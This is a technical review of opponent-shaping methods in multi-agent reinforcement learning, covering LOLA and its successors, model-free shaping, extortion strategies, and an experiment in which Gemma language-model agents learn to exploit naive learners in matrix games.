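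Part of the difficulty is that a network's parameters can't be determined from its behaviour. Rearranging the units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the network's parameters but not its behaviour. An agent can therefore predict its opponent's moves correctly and still have the wrong estimate of the opponent's parameters, but LOLA takes derivatives with respect to those parameters. Foerster and colleagues attribute the weaker result to noise and bias from the estimated model.

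Zhao and colleagues, who include Foerster, later reported bugs in the original code for the game, which they say make the original results "irreproducible". When both agents reached a coin at the same time, for example, the red agent always got it. In the corrected version, LOLA-DiCE agents quickly learned to defect. Zhao and colleagues also changed the estimator, the networks and the length of the episodes, so the bugs may not explain the whole difference. Still, the figures of 80% and 60% are much weaker evidence than the results from the prisoner's dilemma, which other researchers have reproduced.

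### Who gains from switching to LOLA

If a LOLA agent can exploit the predictability of a naive learner, a more sophisticated agent might exploit the predictability of LOLA. One candidate is second-order LOLA, which assumes that its opponent is a LOLA agent rather than a naive learner. In general, an agent of order n + 1 calculates its step as

δ · ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + the opponent's step at order n)

where order 0 is naive learning and order 1 is LOLA. Second-order LOLA already needs third derivatives, so Foerster and colleagues tested it only where they could calculate these exactly. The average rewards per round in the prisoner's dilemma were as follows, with the row agent's first:

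| | Against naive | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |

Two naive learners each get −1.99. If one switches to LOLA, it gets −1.28 and its opponent also improves, to −1.54. If the opponent switches too, both get −1.04. A player therefore does better with LOLA than with naive learning whatever the other player uses, including second-order LOLA.

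Second-order LOLA does worse than LOLA against both LOLA agents and naive learners. Against a LOLA agent, switching from LOLA to second-order LOLA reduces a player's reward from −1.04 to −1.17 and its opponent's by 0.10. Against a naive learner, the switch reduces the player's reward from −1.28 to −1.46, perhaps because the player now wrongly assumes that its opponent looks ahead. Among these three learning rules, two LOLA agents are in equilibrium, since neither gains by switching.

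The comparison is encouraging but narrow. It covers one game with exact derivatives and one step size, and the only challengers are naive learning and a close relative of LOLA. An opponent could instead search over many complete strategies and keep whichever earns most against a LOLA learner. Foerster and colleagues leave this kind of global search to future work. They expect that LOLA can be exploited, just as it exploits naive learners, unless LOLA is an equilibrium among learning rules in general, which they do not prove.

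Higher orders also don't remove the basic mismatch. Two LOLA agents each wrongly treat the other as naive, and two second-order agents each wrongly treat the other as first-order. Raising the order to infinity would solve the problem if the successive updates converged, but *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) shows that they don't always converge, even in simple games.

### What a LOLA agent has to know

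The shaping term contains the gradient of the opponent's return, so a LOLA agent needs to know the opponent's rewards as well as its policy. Opponent modelling estimates only the policy. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, the LOLA agent inferred its opponents' policies from their moves, but the researchers gave it both players' payoffs. In a negotiation or a market, the other side may want to keep its payoffs private.

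The agent also needs a differentiable formula for how its opponent learns. In the original rule, this is one naive gradient step on the opponent's parameters. The opponent doesn't have to be a neural network. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies the same mathematics to an opponent that updates its beliefs by a known, smooth rule, and treats LOLA as the special case in which parameters take the place of beliefs. But a LOLA agent can do little to shape an opponent that learns in an unknown way or changes its strategy in sudden jumps. If its assumption about the opponent's learning is wrong, the agent may try hard to elicit a response that never comes. Letcher and colleagues describe a game about a tandem bicycle in which this leaves two LOLA agents both worse off.

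In the experiments, both agents keep their policies fixed while they play a batch of episodes, and then update. Foerster and colleagues compare this to a fleet of self-driving cars whose operator collects data and periodically sends out a new policy. This schedule gives each agent a clear "next update" to anticipate. An opponent that adapts within an episode fits this schedule less well.

LOLA also accounts for the effect of only one opponent update, although an opponent may need hundreds to go from defecting to cooperating. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists this among the method's main limitations, along with its need for a known learning rule and its noisy higher derivatives.

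A large imagined learning rate η can partly make up for looking only one update ahead. In the example with x, y and q, agent 1 learned to return cooperation only if η was above one eighth. A real opponent might learn far more slowly, but the designer chooses η and need not match it to the opponent's true rate. In the DiCE experiments, each agent imagined an opponent step of size 1, while the actual learning rate was 0.3. A large η treats many small updates as one large update. This strengthens the shaping term, but the first-order expansion is accurate only for small steps.

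Finally, the second derivatives are computationally demanding. OpenAI notes that LOLA works best with large batches and complete episodes, which take a lot of memory and computation, and that it can become unstable when agents have to model their opponents. Simulating more opponent updates lets the agent look further ahead, but each additional update needs its own batch of play, and the computer has to keep the whole chain of updates in memory to differentiate through it.

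## Where LOLA fails and how its successors repair it

Two LOLA agents cooperate in the iterated prisoner's dilemma even though each wrongly assumes the other is a naive learner. In the tandem bicycle game of Letcher and colleagues, the same mistake leaves both agents worse off than two naive learners. Their paper proposed the first of three repairs, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS). Consistent LOLA (COLA) and proximal LOLA (POLA) followed in 2022, each aimed at a different defect.

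### The Tandem game

Two riders share a tandem bicycle but face opposite ways. One pedals with force x and the other with force y, and a negative number means pedalling backwards. Each rider tries to minimise a loss, so lower numbers are better:

L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x

L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y

The squared term penalises the riders for working against each other, and the second term rewards each for pedalling forwards. The average of the two losses is s² − s, where s = x + y. A naive learner pedals harder when s is below 1 and eases off when it is above 1. Two naive learners therefore settle at s = 1, where their average loss is 0.

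Suppose they have settled with x = y = 0.5, and a LOLA agent takes over the first set of pedals. If it raised x to 0.6, a naive partner with a learning rate of 0.1 would respond by cutting y to 0.48, and the agent's loss would fall from 0 to −0.034. But if the partner is also a LOLA agent, it makes the same calculation and raises its own force to 0.6, which leaves each with a loss of 0.24.

The three parts of the LOLA gradient show where this ends. Letcher and colleagues keep the prediction part, which the original rule left out. With a look-ahead rate η (the learning rate an agent imagines for its opponent) of 0.1, the forward push on each rider is:

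| Part | Formula | At s = 1 | At s = 1.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive gradient | 2 − 2s | 0 | −0.67 |
| Prediction | 4η(s − 1) | 0 | +0.13 |
| Shaping | 4ηs | +0.40 | +0.53 |

At s = 1, where naive learners stop, the shaping term still pushes both agents forward. The three parts cancel only when

s = (1 − 2η) / (1 − 4η)

which is 1.33 at η = 0.1. The average loss there is 0.44, and Letcher and colleagues measured the same figure over 300 runs. The original rule, without the prediction part, also overshoots, to s = 1.25. At η = 0.2 the total rises to 3 and the average loss to 6, and at η = 0.25 the pushes never balance. A tiny look-ahead rate makes the overshoot negligible, but it also makes the shaping too weak to be useful.

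Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant". Each agent pushes forward because it expects the other to yield, and neither does.

### SOS: less shaping near a fixed point

A fixed point is a set of policies at which every agent's naive gradient is zero, such as any x and y that add up to 1 in the Tandem game. The prediction part is also zero there, so LookAhead, which uses only the naive gradient and the prediction part, stays at the fixed point. But LookAhead lacks the shaping that leads LOLA agents to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

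SOS keeps both LookAhead parts in full and multiplies the shaping term by a number p between 0 and 1. It is the same as LookAhead when p = 0 and LOLA when p = 1. SOS recalculates p at every step, setting it to the smaller of two limits.

One limit on p applies when shaping opposes LookAhead. Shaping may then cancel no more than a set fraction of LookAhead's movement, usually half. At LOLA's resting point in the Tandem game, LookAhead pushes each agent back by 0.53 and shaping pushes it forward by 0.53. SOS halves the shaping term, so both agents move back. The other limit applies near a fixed point. Once the length of the naive gradient falls below a threshold, p can't exceed the square of that length. If the length is 0.05, shaping keeps at most 0.25% of its strength.

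Letcher and colleagues prove that, with a small enough learning rate, SOS can settle only at a fixed point. If it starts close enough to a stable fixed point, the multi-agent counterpart of a local minimum, it converges there. It almost never settles at a strict saddle, a fixed point that is unstable in at least one direction. For example, if one player controls x, the other controls y, and both have the loss xy, then x = y = 0 is a strict saddle. Neither player can reduce the loss by moving alone, but it falls without limit if x rises and y falls. These results hold for any number of players with sufficiently smooth losses.

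SOS is guaranteed to converge only locally, so it might still cycle or diverge from a distant starting point. The guarantee also requires an invertible matrix of second derivatives, which rules out a continuous line of fixed points like the one in the Tandem game. The evidence that SOS works in that game is therefore mainly experimental. Its average loss over 300 runs was 0, and it escaped LOLA's resting point even when it started there. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, SOS mostly learned tit-for-tat, with losses almost identical to LOLA's.

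SOS gives up influence near fixed points, including poor ones such as two agents that always defect. For the prisoner's dilemma, Letcher and colleagues deliberately set the threshold low so that SOS would not settle at a poor fixed point. Even in the Tandem game, SOS only restores the naive outcome. The two riders could average −0.25 at s = 0.5, but neither has a reason to stop there.

A LOLA agent can also exploit an SOS agent, as Hutter (2021) found for the Tandem game in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*. Whenever the total lies between 1 and about 1.3, the LOLA agent keeps pushing harder and the SOS agent keeps easing off. Two SOS agents do better than two LOLA agents, but each owner does better by choosing LOLA whatever the other chooses, so the choice of learning algorithm is a prisoner's dilemma.

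### COLA: agents that predict each other correctly

SOS weakens shaping without correcting the false assumption behind it. Higher-order LOLA doesn't reliably correct it either, because its updates may grow with each order. In the Tandem game, at s = 1 with a look-ahead rate of 1, the naive update is 0, the LOLA update is 4, and the updates of the next two orders are 12 and 28.

Willi and colleagues skip the levels and state directly what a correct pair of updates would satisfy. If f₁ and f₂ are the two agents' updates, both written as functions of the current policies, they are consistent when

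f₁ = −η ∇₁ L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)

f₂ = −η ∇₂ L₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)

Each agent then follows its gradient against the update the other actually makes, including how that update depends on its own policy. COLA represents f₁ and f₂ with two neural networks. It trains them on many sampled pairs of policies to reduce the difference between the two sides of each equation. The trained networks then supply the updates when the agents learn to play. COLA needs only second derivatives.

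In the Tandem game at a look-ahead rate of 1, the squared error in the equations was 128 for LOLA, 131,072 for sixth-order LOLA and practically zero for COLA. The equations were harder to solve in the prisoner's dilemma, where COLA's error was about 1, still far below fourth-order LOLA's 381. At this rate, COLA agents learned a noisy strategy similar to tit-for-tat and came close to the best possible total payoff. At a rate of 0.03, agents ended up defecting under every method Willi and colleagues tried.

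Letcher and colleagues had suggested that LOLA overshoots because of its inconsistency. Willi and colleagues disprove this. At η = 0.1, their formula for consistent updates in the Tandem game gives a resting point at s ≈ 1.17, with an average loss of 0.20, which is less than half of LOLA's loss but still worse than naive learning. Each agent now correctly expects that pushing forward will make the other's next step less forward than it would have been, and both act on that expectation. The arrogance therefore comes partly from shaping the other agent's learning. Willi and colleagues describe this arrogance as a fundamental open problem.

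Consistency makes learning more stable. In a game where the losses are xy and −xy, which resembles matching pennies, LOLA and SOS diverge at any look-ahead rate above 1, while the consistent linear update converges at every rate, and faster at higher ones. COLA was also tested in an ultimatum game, where one player could offer an equal split of $10 or keep $8, and the other could reject the unequal offer, leaving both with nothing. Only COLA reliably learned the equal split, which it did at a high look-ahead rate, but at low rates every method led to the unequal one.

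### POLA: limiting changes in behaviour

Zhao and colleagues traced part of LOLA's unreliability with neural networks to the way a policy is written down.

Suppose an agent cooperates with probability logistic(θ), with θ = 0, and its return falls by 1 for each unit increase in that probability. One gradient step with a learning rate of 1 changes θ by −0.25, and the agent then cooperates 44% of the time. A programmer could write the same policy as logistic(2φ), with φ = 0. A gradient step with the same learning rate then changes φ by −0.5, and the agent cooperates 27% of the time. The two versions behave differently after the update, even though they started with the same policy, because the gradient measures distance in parameters.

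The way a policy is parameterized can change which equilibrium LOLA agents reach, as well as how fast they reach it. Zhao and colleagues showed this by mixing the five parameters of a memory-one policy, which left the agent able to represent all the same policies. Raising one parameter made the agent more likely to cooperate after it had cooperated and its opponent had defected, but less likely to cooperate in every other situation. LOLA learns perfect tit-for-tat with the unmixed parameters, but with the mixed ones it learned to cooperate almost only after being exploited.

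POLA replaces the gradient step with a small optimisation problem. The agent looks for the new policy π₁′ that minimises

L₁(π₁′, π₂′) + β · D(π₁, π₁′)

Here π₂′ is the opponent's policy after it responds to π₁′ with its own update, which POLA defines in the same way. D measures how much the agent's action probabilities have changed, and β sets how heavily that change counts. This is called a proximal method because it keeps each new solution close to the previous one. Zhao and colleagues prove that, because every term depends only on behaviour, equivalent policies receive equivalent updates, provided the problem has a single best solution. LOLA is the special case that uses first-order approximations and measures distance between parameters.

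Exact solutions are usually out of reach, so the experiments used approximations. In the prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory, the average probabilities of cooperating over 20 runs were as follows, with the agent's own last move first:

| Method and form of policy | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, neural network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
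| POLA, neural network | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| LOLA, mixed parameters | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| POLA, mixed parameters | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.18 |

POLA's policies are more forgiving than tit-for-tat, but they still reward cooperation. LOLA's neural networks did better when Zhao and colleagues increased the benefit of cooperating. When that benefit was highest, the networks cooperated 97% of the time after both agents had cooperated.

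The researchers then gave the agents recurrent networks that could use the full history of play. LOLA agents often learned to defect, while POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other and usually defected against an opponent that always defected. The contrast was the same in the Coin Game, where POLA agents came close to the maximum reward for cooperation and did not let a greedy opponent exploit them. POLA agents cooperated slightly less when they had to infer each other's policies from observed moves.

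These results take a lot of computation. Even in a Coin Game with a grid of only nine squares, a full POLA update consisted of 200 small steps, each with three batches of 2,000 simulated episodes. A single run took about a day on one graphics processor.

POLA's advantage also depends on the opponents and the setting. Lee and colleagues included a reconstruction of POLA in their 2026 tournament, which scored each method from 0 for the worst entrant to 1 for the best. POLA scored higher than LOLA in matching pennies (0.71 to 0.35) but lower in the prisoner's dilemma (0.39 to 0.66). It also scored lower in chicken (0.01 to 0.69), where each player prefers to go straight while the other swerves, and both suffer if neither swerves. The reconstruction used simple policies without neural networks, so the tournament did not test POLA where it should help most. Still, the results suggest that removing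 the dependence on parameters isn't enough for an agent to succeed against varied opponents.

### Learning between transparent agents

Most of these experiments test whether learners can learn to cooperate. Hutter also tested whether they keep cooperating, using agents that can predict each other's moves. Two agents play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, update their policies and play again. Before moving, each can predict what the other will do against it. To stop them from predicting each other's predictions forever, Hutter required each agent to move without a prediction at least one time in a thousand.

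Four probabilities describe a policy: how often the agent uses a prediction, how often it cooperates without one, how often it cooperates after predicting cooperation, and how often it cooperates after predicting defection. An agent can therefore commit to something like tit-for-tat within a single round by copying the move it predicts. Starting from random policies, naive learners always ended up defecting, while LOLA agents almost always cooperated when the look-ahead rate was about three times the actual learning rate.

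Hutter then started both kinds of learner close to the copying policy. Initially, they used predictions about 95% of the time and cooperated about 95% of the time without a prediction or after predicting cooperation, but 5% of the time after predicting defection. All of them cooperated at first, but cooperation among naive learners began to decay after a few hundred updates, while among LOLA agents it remained stable for all 1,000.

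The decay begins because an agent does slightly better by cooperating unconditionally with a partner that nearly always copies, since copying an occasional defection invites another in return. A naive learner therefore relies less on its predictions. Its partner then has less to lose by defecting and eventually learns to defect. The shaping term counteracts the drift toward unconditional cooperation by accounting for what the partner will learn from it. The agents therefore needed opponent-aware learning in this game even after they had a good policy.

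The results in Chicken were much less encouraging. A player that went straight earned 40 if the other swerved, and the other got 0. If both swerved, each earned 30, and if they crashed, each lost 30. With naive learners, one agent always went straight and the other always swerved. Shaping gave each agent a way to force the other to swerve, and the look-ahead rate determined which one succeeded. A higher rate helped only up to a point. A LOLA agent with a rate of 3 beat one with a rate of 1, averaging 33 to 9.8, but it also beat one with a rate of 10, averaging 39.4 to 1. Two agents with a rate of 3 averaged 21, hardly more than the naive learners' average of 20.

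At high look-ahead rates, agents using the original first-order versions of LOLA or SOS crashed into each other. SOS limits shaping only when it conflicts with LookAhead, but here the mistake is in LookAhead itself, which predicts that the opponent will swerve and so makes going straight appear safe. Letcher and colleagues' guarantees do not cover such high rates. Willi and colleagues found the same crashes, but COLA agents learned to swerve.

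### Short foresight and a differentiable opponent

SOS removes LOLA's tendency to settle away from fixed points, but its agents still treat each other as naive learners. COLA corrects that assumption, though it leaves some of the overshoot. Unlike SOS and COLA, POLA makes the update independent of how a policy is parameterized, but a POLA agent still doesn't account for its opponent shaping it in return. Zhao and colleagues propose parameter-independent versions of SOS and COLA as future work.

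Even a combination would share two limits with LOLA. One is that it would look only a short way ahead. SOS and COLA look one opponent update ahead, and POLA looked only two small steps ahead in the Coin Game. When Zhao and colleagues tried more steps, memory limits forced them to use smaller and therefore noisier batches.

The other limit is that the agent needs a differentiable model of its opponent. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, learning such a model from interaction may often be computationally infeasible. Lee and colleagues write that all three methods also need the opponent's payoffs and learning rule.

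In *Meta-Value Learning*, Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023) address LOLA's short foresight. They point out that a LOLA agent also ignores its own future learning, since it anticipates an update to the opponent's policy while holding its own fixed. Their agent learns to estimate the discounted sum of its returns over all future updates by both players, and follows the gradient of that estimate. It can look many updates ahead without differentiating through each one. But it still needs its opponent's parameters to compute the estimate, unlike model-free methods that treat the opponent's learning as a black box.

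## Shaping an opponent over a whole course of training

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) treats the opponent's whole course of learning as one larger game. Its agent, M-FOS, learns to play that game by trial and error, which avoids LOLA's short lookahead and its need for a differentiable opponent.

### The meta-game

In the larger game, called the meta-game, a single step is a whole episode of the original game:

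| | Iterated prisoner's dilemma | Meta-game |
|---|---|---|
| **One step** | One round | One episode, followed by the opponent's update |
| **State** | The moves in the last round | Both agents' policies in the last episode |
| **Action** | Cooperate or defect | A complete policy for the next episode |
| **Reward** | The payoff for the round | The return for the episode |

At each step, M-FOS looks at the two policies from the last episode and chooses a new policy, θ₁. The agents play an episode, and M-FOS receives its return, V₁(θ₁, θ₂). The opponent then learns from the encounter by whatever rule it uses:

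θ₂ ← f(θ₁, θ₂)

After 100 steps the meta-game ends, and another begins against a new opponent with random starting probabilities. M-FOS is trained to increase the sum of the 100 returns, so it can learn a strategy that does poorly in early episodes if that strategy shapes the opponent in a way that leads to higher returns later.

LOLA has to differentiate f, whereas M-FOS treats f as part of how the environment responds to an action. Its policy-gradient step multiplies the return by the gradient of the agent's own action probabilities, so it needs neither a formula for f nor its derivative. M-FOS can therefore train against any learner it can play often enough, even one whose policy changes in sudden jumps, and it doesn't require the opponent's payoffs. It had access to the opponent's exact policy in the simple matrix games, but only to the resulting play in the Coin Game.

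Learning to shape an opponent over a whole course of training takes a great deal of experience. One version of M-FOS trained on batches of 4,096 meta-games, each with 100 opponent updates. In *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, Fung, Wan and colleagues (2024) prove an upper bound on the experience that a simplified M-FOS needs. The bound grows exponentially with the number of agents and with the number of state-action pairs in the original game. In matching pennies, it rises by a factor of 16 for each extra step of history the agent considers.

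### Scores against naive learners and LOLA

Lu and colleagues used the same payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma as the LOLA experiments, with −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. M-FOS did better than mutual cooperation against every learner except itself:

| Opponent | M-FOS | Opponent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

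LOLA, by comparison, earned only −1.30 against the naive learner, even though it could differentiate through the learner's updates.

The naive learner scored −2.14, though it could have guaranteed itself at least −2 by always defecting. It did worse because it always adapted one step too late. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner mostly cooperated, then switched back and forth between a policy that partly rewarded cooperation and one that defected. A learner that still cooperates half the time when M-FOS starts defecting gets −2.5 in that episode. Its next update makes it defect more, but a single gradient step isn't enough to make it always defect, and by then M-FOS may have changed policy again.

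Foerster and colleagues had left open whether a wider search over strategies could find one that exploits LOLA. Lu and colleagues found one with M-FOS, which they trained in two ways, reporting the better score for each opponent. With PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, M-FOS and LOLA ended up cooperating, at −1.03 and −1.02. Only a genetic algorithm, which tries many random variants and keeps the best, found the exploitative strategy that left LOLA with −2.09.

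M-FOS also beat naive learners in matching pennies. It repeatedly drew them into predictable play and won by an average of 0.20 points per round. In chicken, however, it lost to LOLA, scoring −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. After its first update, a LOLA agent tends to drive straight whatever the other player does, and M-FOS had to begin with a random policy. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS learn its opening policy too, it won, scoring 0.5 to LOLA's −1.5.

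### Extortion

To remove the advantage M-FOS gains from slow learners, Lu and colleagues gave it an opponent that sees M-FOS's next policy and takes a thousand gradient steps to find the best reply. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, having rediscovered a kind of strategy that mathematicians had overlooked for decades.

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs. In an extortion strategy, the relation favours the player who imposes it. The following example is an extortion strategy for the payoffs above. Each outcome lists the extortioner's own move first, and "surplus" means the payoff above the −2 of mutual defection:

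| Last round | Chance of cooperating next | Change in cooperation | Own surplus | Opponent's surplus | Own surplus − 3 × opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| CD | 0.3 | −0.7 | −1 | 2 | −7 |
| DC | 0.5 | +0.5 | 2 | −1 | +5 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column compares the chance of cooperating next with what the extortioner has just done, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long game these changes must average out to zero, because a player's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever. The last column is exactly ten times the third, so it must average zero as well. Writing V₁ and V₂ for the average payoffs per round, without discounting, this means

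V₁ + 2 = 3 × (V₂ + 2)

The argument doesn't depend on the opponent's strategy, so the relation holds whatever the opponent does. If the opponent always defects, both players get −2. If it always cooperates, it gets −1.57 and the extortioner gets −0.71. The extortioner gains three points for every point the opponent gains, and the opponent gains most by always cooperating. Press and Dyson write that the best response of a player that simply adapts to improve its own score is "to accede to the extortion".

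M-FOS's score of −0.71 matches what this three-to-one extortioner would get against an opponent that always cooperates. When Lu and colleagues plotted the payoffs from different replies to M-FOS's policy, the points lay close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the policy always defects after its opponent defects, but cooperates only most of the time after its opponent cooperates.

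Extortion is milder than what happened to the naive learner. An extorted player still does better than it would in mutual defection, so it has a good reason to keep cooperating. The foundation notes that some people nevertheless refuse, and "discipline" an extortioner by accepting a lower payoff themselves until the extortioner relents. None of M-FOS's opponents learned to do this, except possibly M-FOS itself.

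Shaping can also benefit both players. When the researchers rewarded M-FOS for the players' average payoff, it led every opponent they tested into full cooperation. Without that change in the reward, it extorted weaker learners whenever it could.

### From naive opponents to self-play

Two M-FOS agents that train together face the moving-target problem again in the meta-game. Each is a naive learner at that level, so the outcome depends heavily on where they start. Lu and colleagues therefore trained M-FOS against only naive learners at first, then slowly raised the chance of meeting another M-FOS agent until no naive learners were left. This gave the agents time to adapt to each mixture of opponents.

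An M-FOS agent that trains only with naive learners ends up exploiting them. After training gradually switched from naive learners to self-play, the agents mostly played tit-for-tat with each other and averaged −1.01, slightly better than the −1.09 of two LOLA agents in the same experiments. Starting with naive learners appears to matter, since an agent that can already shape a learner gives its new partner something to respond to. But Lu and colleagues do not report any self-play without this schedule, so how much it contributes is unknown.

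### Memory within an episode and across episodes

Reading and writing whole policies is practical when a policy is five probabilities, but not when it is a large neural network. In the Coin Game, M-FOS therefore used two networks. One played the game, and the other processed the last episode and produced a list of numbers that adjusted how the first network would play the next episode.

In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) argue that a shaper needs two kinds of memory, history and context, but only one network. History is what has happened so far in the current episode, which an agent needs for strategies such as tit-for-tat. Context is what has happened across episodes, which shows how the opponent is learning. For example, if the opponent cooperated in 30% of rounds in one episode and 60% in the next, the shaper's recent behaviour is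 probably working. Their agent, Shaper, is a single recurrent network that keeps its memory from one episode to the next and resets it only after a trial, a series of episodes with the same learning opponent.

Khan and colleagues tested the trained shapers against new naive learners in matrix games that lasted up to a hundred times as long as those in earlier work. They compared Shaper with M-FOS and with the Good Shepherd, a similar method whose agent sees at most the previous round:

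| Method | Prisoner's dilemma: shaper | Prisoner's dilemma: opponent | Matching pennies: shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | −0.1 | −2.8 | 0.9 |
| M-FOS | −0.6 | −2.3 | 0.8 |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0 | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Two naive learners | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 |

Matching pennies shows why memory matters. An agent that can't adapt during a trial has to play at random, because the opponent would learn to beat any other fixed policy. With memory, an agent can see what the opponent has just learned and change its own play before the opponent learns to beat it.

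In another test, the opponent suddenly stopped learning after two episodes of the prisoner's dilemma. Shaping is pointless from then on, and the best reply is to exploit the opponent's fixed policy. Shaper adapted to the change and defected, whether the opponent had frozen as a cooperator or a defector. It averaged −0.8, compared with −1.25 for a version that lost its memory between episodes. Memory between episodes isn't always necessary, though. In matching pennies with two-round episodes, Shaper scored 0.5 and the version without this memory scored 0, but with 100-round episodes both scored 0.5, because a long episode reveals enough about the opponent's current policy.

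The most demanding test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which agents walk around a grid and collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins. When two agents interact, the mix of coins each has collected sets its chance of cooperating. Shaping benefited both sides, with Shaper earning 22.44 per episode and its opponent 21.49, compared with 5.56 each for two naive learners. Shaper achieved this partly by picking up most of the coins early in a trial, especially the "defect" ones. That left the opponent with mainly "cooperate" coins, and it found that collecting them brought rewards.

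### A weakness in the Coin Game

M-FOS beat a naive learner by 44.26 points to −24.62 in the Coin Game, which Lu and colleagues took as a sign that the method could handle complex games. Khan and colleagues found two reasons to doubt that the game was a good test of this.

A shaper that has played many times can beat a newcomer just by being quicker. It can reach every coin first, and an opponent that never gets a coin has nothing to learn from. To check this, Khan and colleagues replaced the shaper with a naive learner that had finished training. After they changed how the agents saw the grid, newcomers could learn against it. The trained naive learner averaged only 0.70 against them, so speed alone did not explain Shaper's 4.63.

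The other problem is that an agent can infer past behaviour from the current state of the Coin Game. If both agents and a coin are on the same square, they almost certainly both went for the previous coin, so one of them was taking a coin of the other's colour. An agent can therefore retaliate without memory. The Good Shepherd, whose network has no memory, scored 5.44, at least as well as Shaper. A high score in the Coin Game is therefore poor evidence that an agent can follow and influence an opponent's behaviour over time.

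### ShapeLLM

M-FOS and Shaper use small networks built for the purpose. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025, ICLR 2026) applies the same idea to language models. These models are transformers, which have no recurrent memory to carry from one episode to the next, so the paper's method, ShapeLLM, puts the necessary memory into the prompt.

Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with about two billion parameters. Each received a prompt listing the payoffs and had to answer with one letter, such as C or D. Training changed only a small set of added parameters in each copy.

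A trial consisted of five episodes of 20 rounds, with five games running in parallel. The naive learner saw only the moves in the previous round and updated after every episode. The shaper also saw a running count of the outcomes in the trial, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3", and updated only after the whole trial. Its training therefore favored moves that increased its reward after the opponent had learned from them.

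The researchers then had each trained pair play 100 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation paid 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector got 4 and a lone cooperator 0. The average rewards per round were:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
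| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Modified prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The figures for naive learners in chicken are averages over runs in which one player always swerved and got 1, while the other drove straight and got 3. With a shaper, the opponent was the one that swerved in every run. In the stag hunt, 90% of the naive pairs settled for hunting hare, the safe option, which gave each player 1. All the pairs with a shaper learned to hunt stag together, which gave each player 4.

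In the modified prisoner's dilemma, the shaper got 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation, and the opponent's payoffs stayed the same. All runs ended in cooperation. The researchers also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, much like the shared reward that had worked for M-FOS, but found that this shifted the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and the opponent defects.

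### Why the victim doesn't defect

The shaper's score of 3.96 in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma is close to the highest possible, and too high to be the result of extortion. A player that always defects gets at least 1 per round, but the victim got 0.10. The two scores together mean that the victim cooperated while the shaper defected in about 97% of rounds. The victim would have raised its reward roughly tenfold by switching to defection.

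One explanation is that the shaper keeps steering the victim's learning, as M-FOS did when it alternated between policies. Another is that the victim had stopped exploring. Suppose that it cooperates with probability p = logistic(z), and that defecting would now pay 1 more per round. The gradient that pushes z towards defection then has size

p(1 − p) × 1

This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.001 at p = 0.999, so the victim would learn 250 times more slowly. It would also have little data on defection, because each update used 100 rounds of play, and a player that defects once in a thousand rounds would defect in only about one update in ten. A shaper could therefore reward cooperation until the victim almost never defected, and then gradually withdraw the reward.

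The course of training fits this account. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady, which kept the victim cooperating, and finally let it decline slowly towards zero. The training software also lacked an entropy bonus, a standard addition to PPO that rewards an agent for keeping its choices varied. When the researchers reversed the order of the actions in the prompt, both models began by cooperating about 99% of the time, and in some runs their policies never changed. In matching pennies, two naive learners trained with the usual settings adopted fixed, predictable strategies instead of playing randomly, and the researchers had to cut the learning rate tenfold to prevent this.

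The researchers did add an entropy bonus for the reversed prompt, and the shaper still won by 3.99 to 0.02. But they reduced the bonus to zero early in training, so we can't tell from this experiment what a victim that kept exploring would have done.

Still, the victim can't simply have been stuck from the start, because it learned to defect when it had an ordinary partner and the same learning settings. The researchers also varied its initial behaviour by changing the letters that stood for the two moves, since the untrained model prefers some letters to others. Victims that began by cooperating about 75%, 50% and 25% of the time ended with 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07 points per round. The least cooperative victims had to learn to cooperate before the shaper could exploit them, and the shaper kept cooperating for longer against them, so it did influence their learning, whatever happened afterwards.

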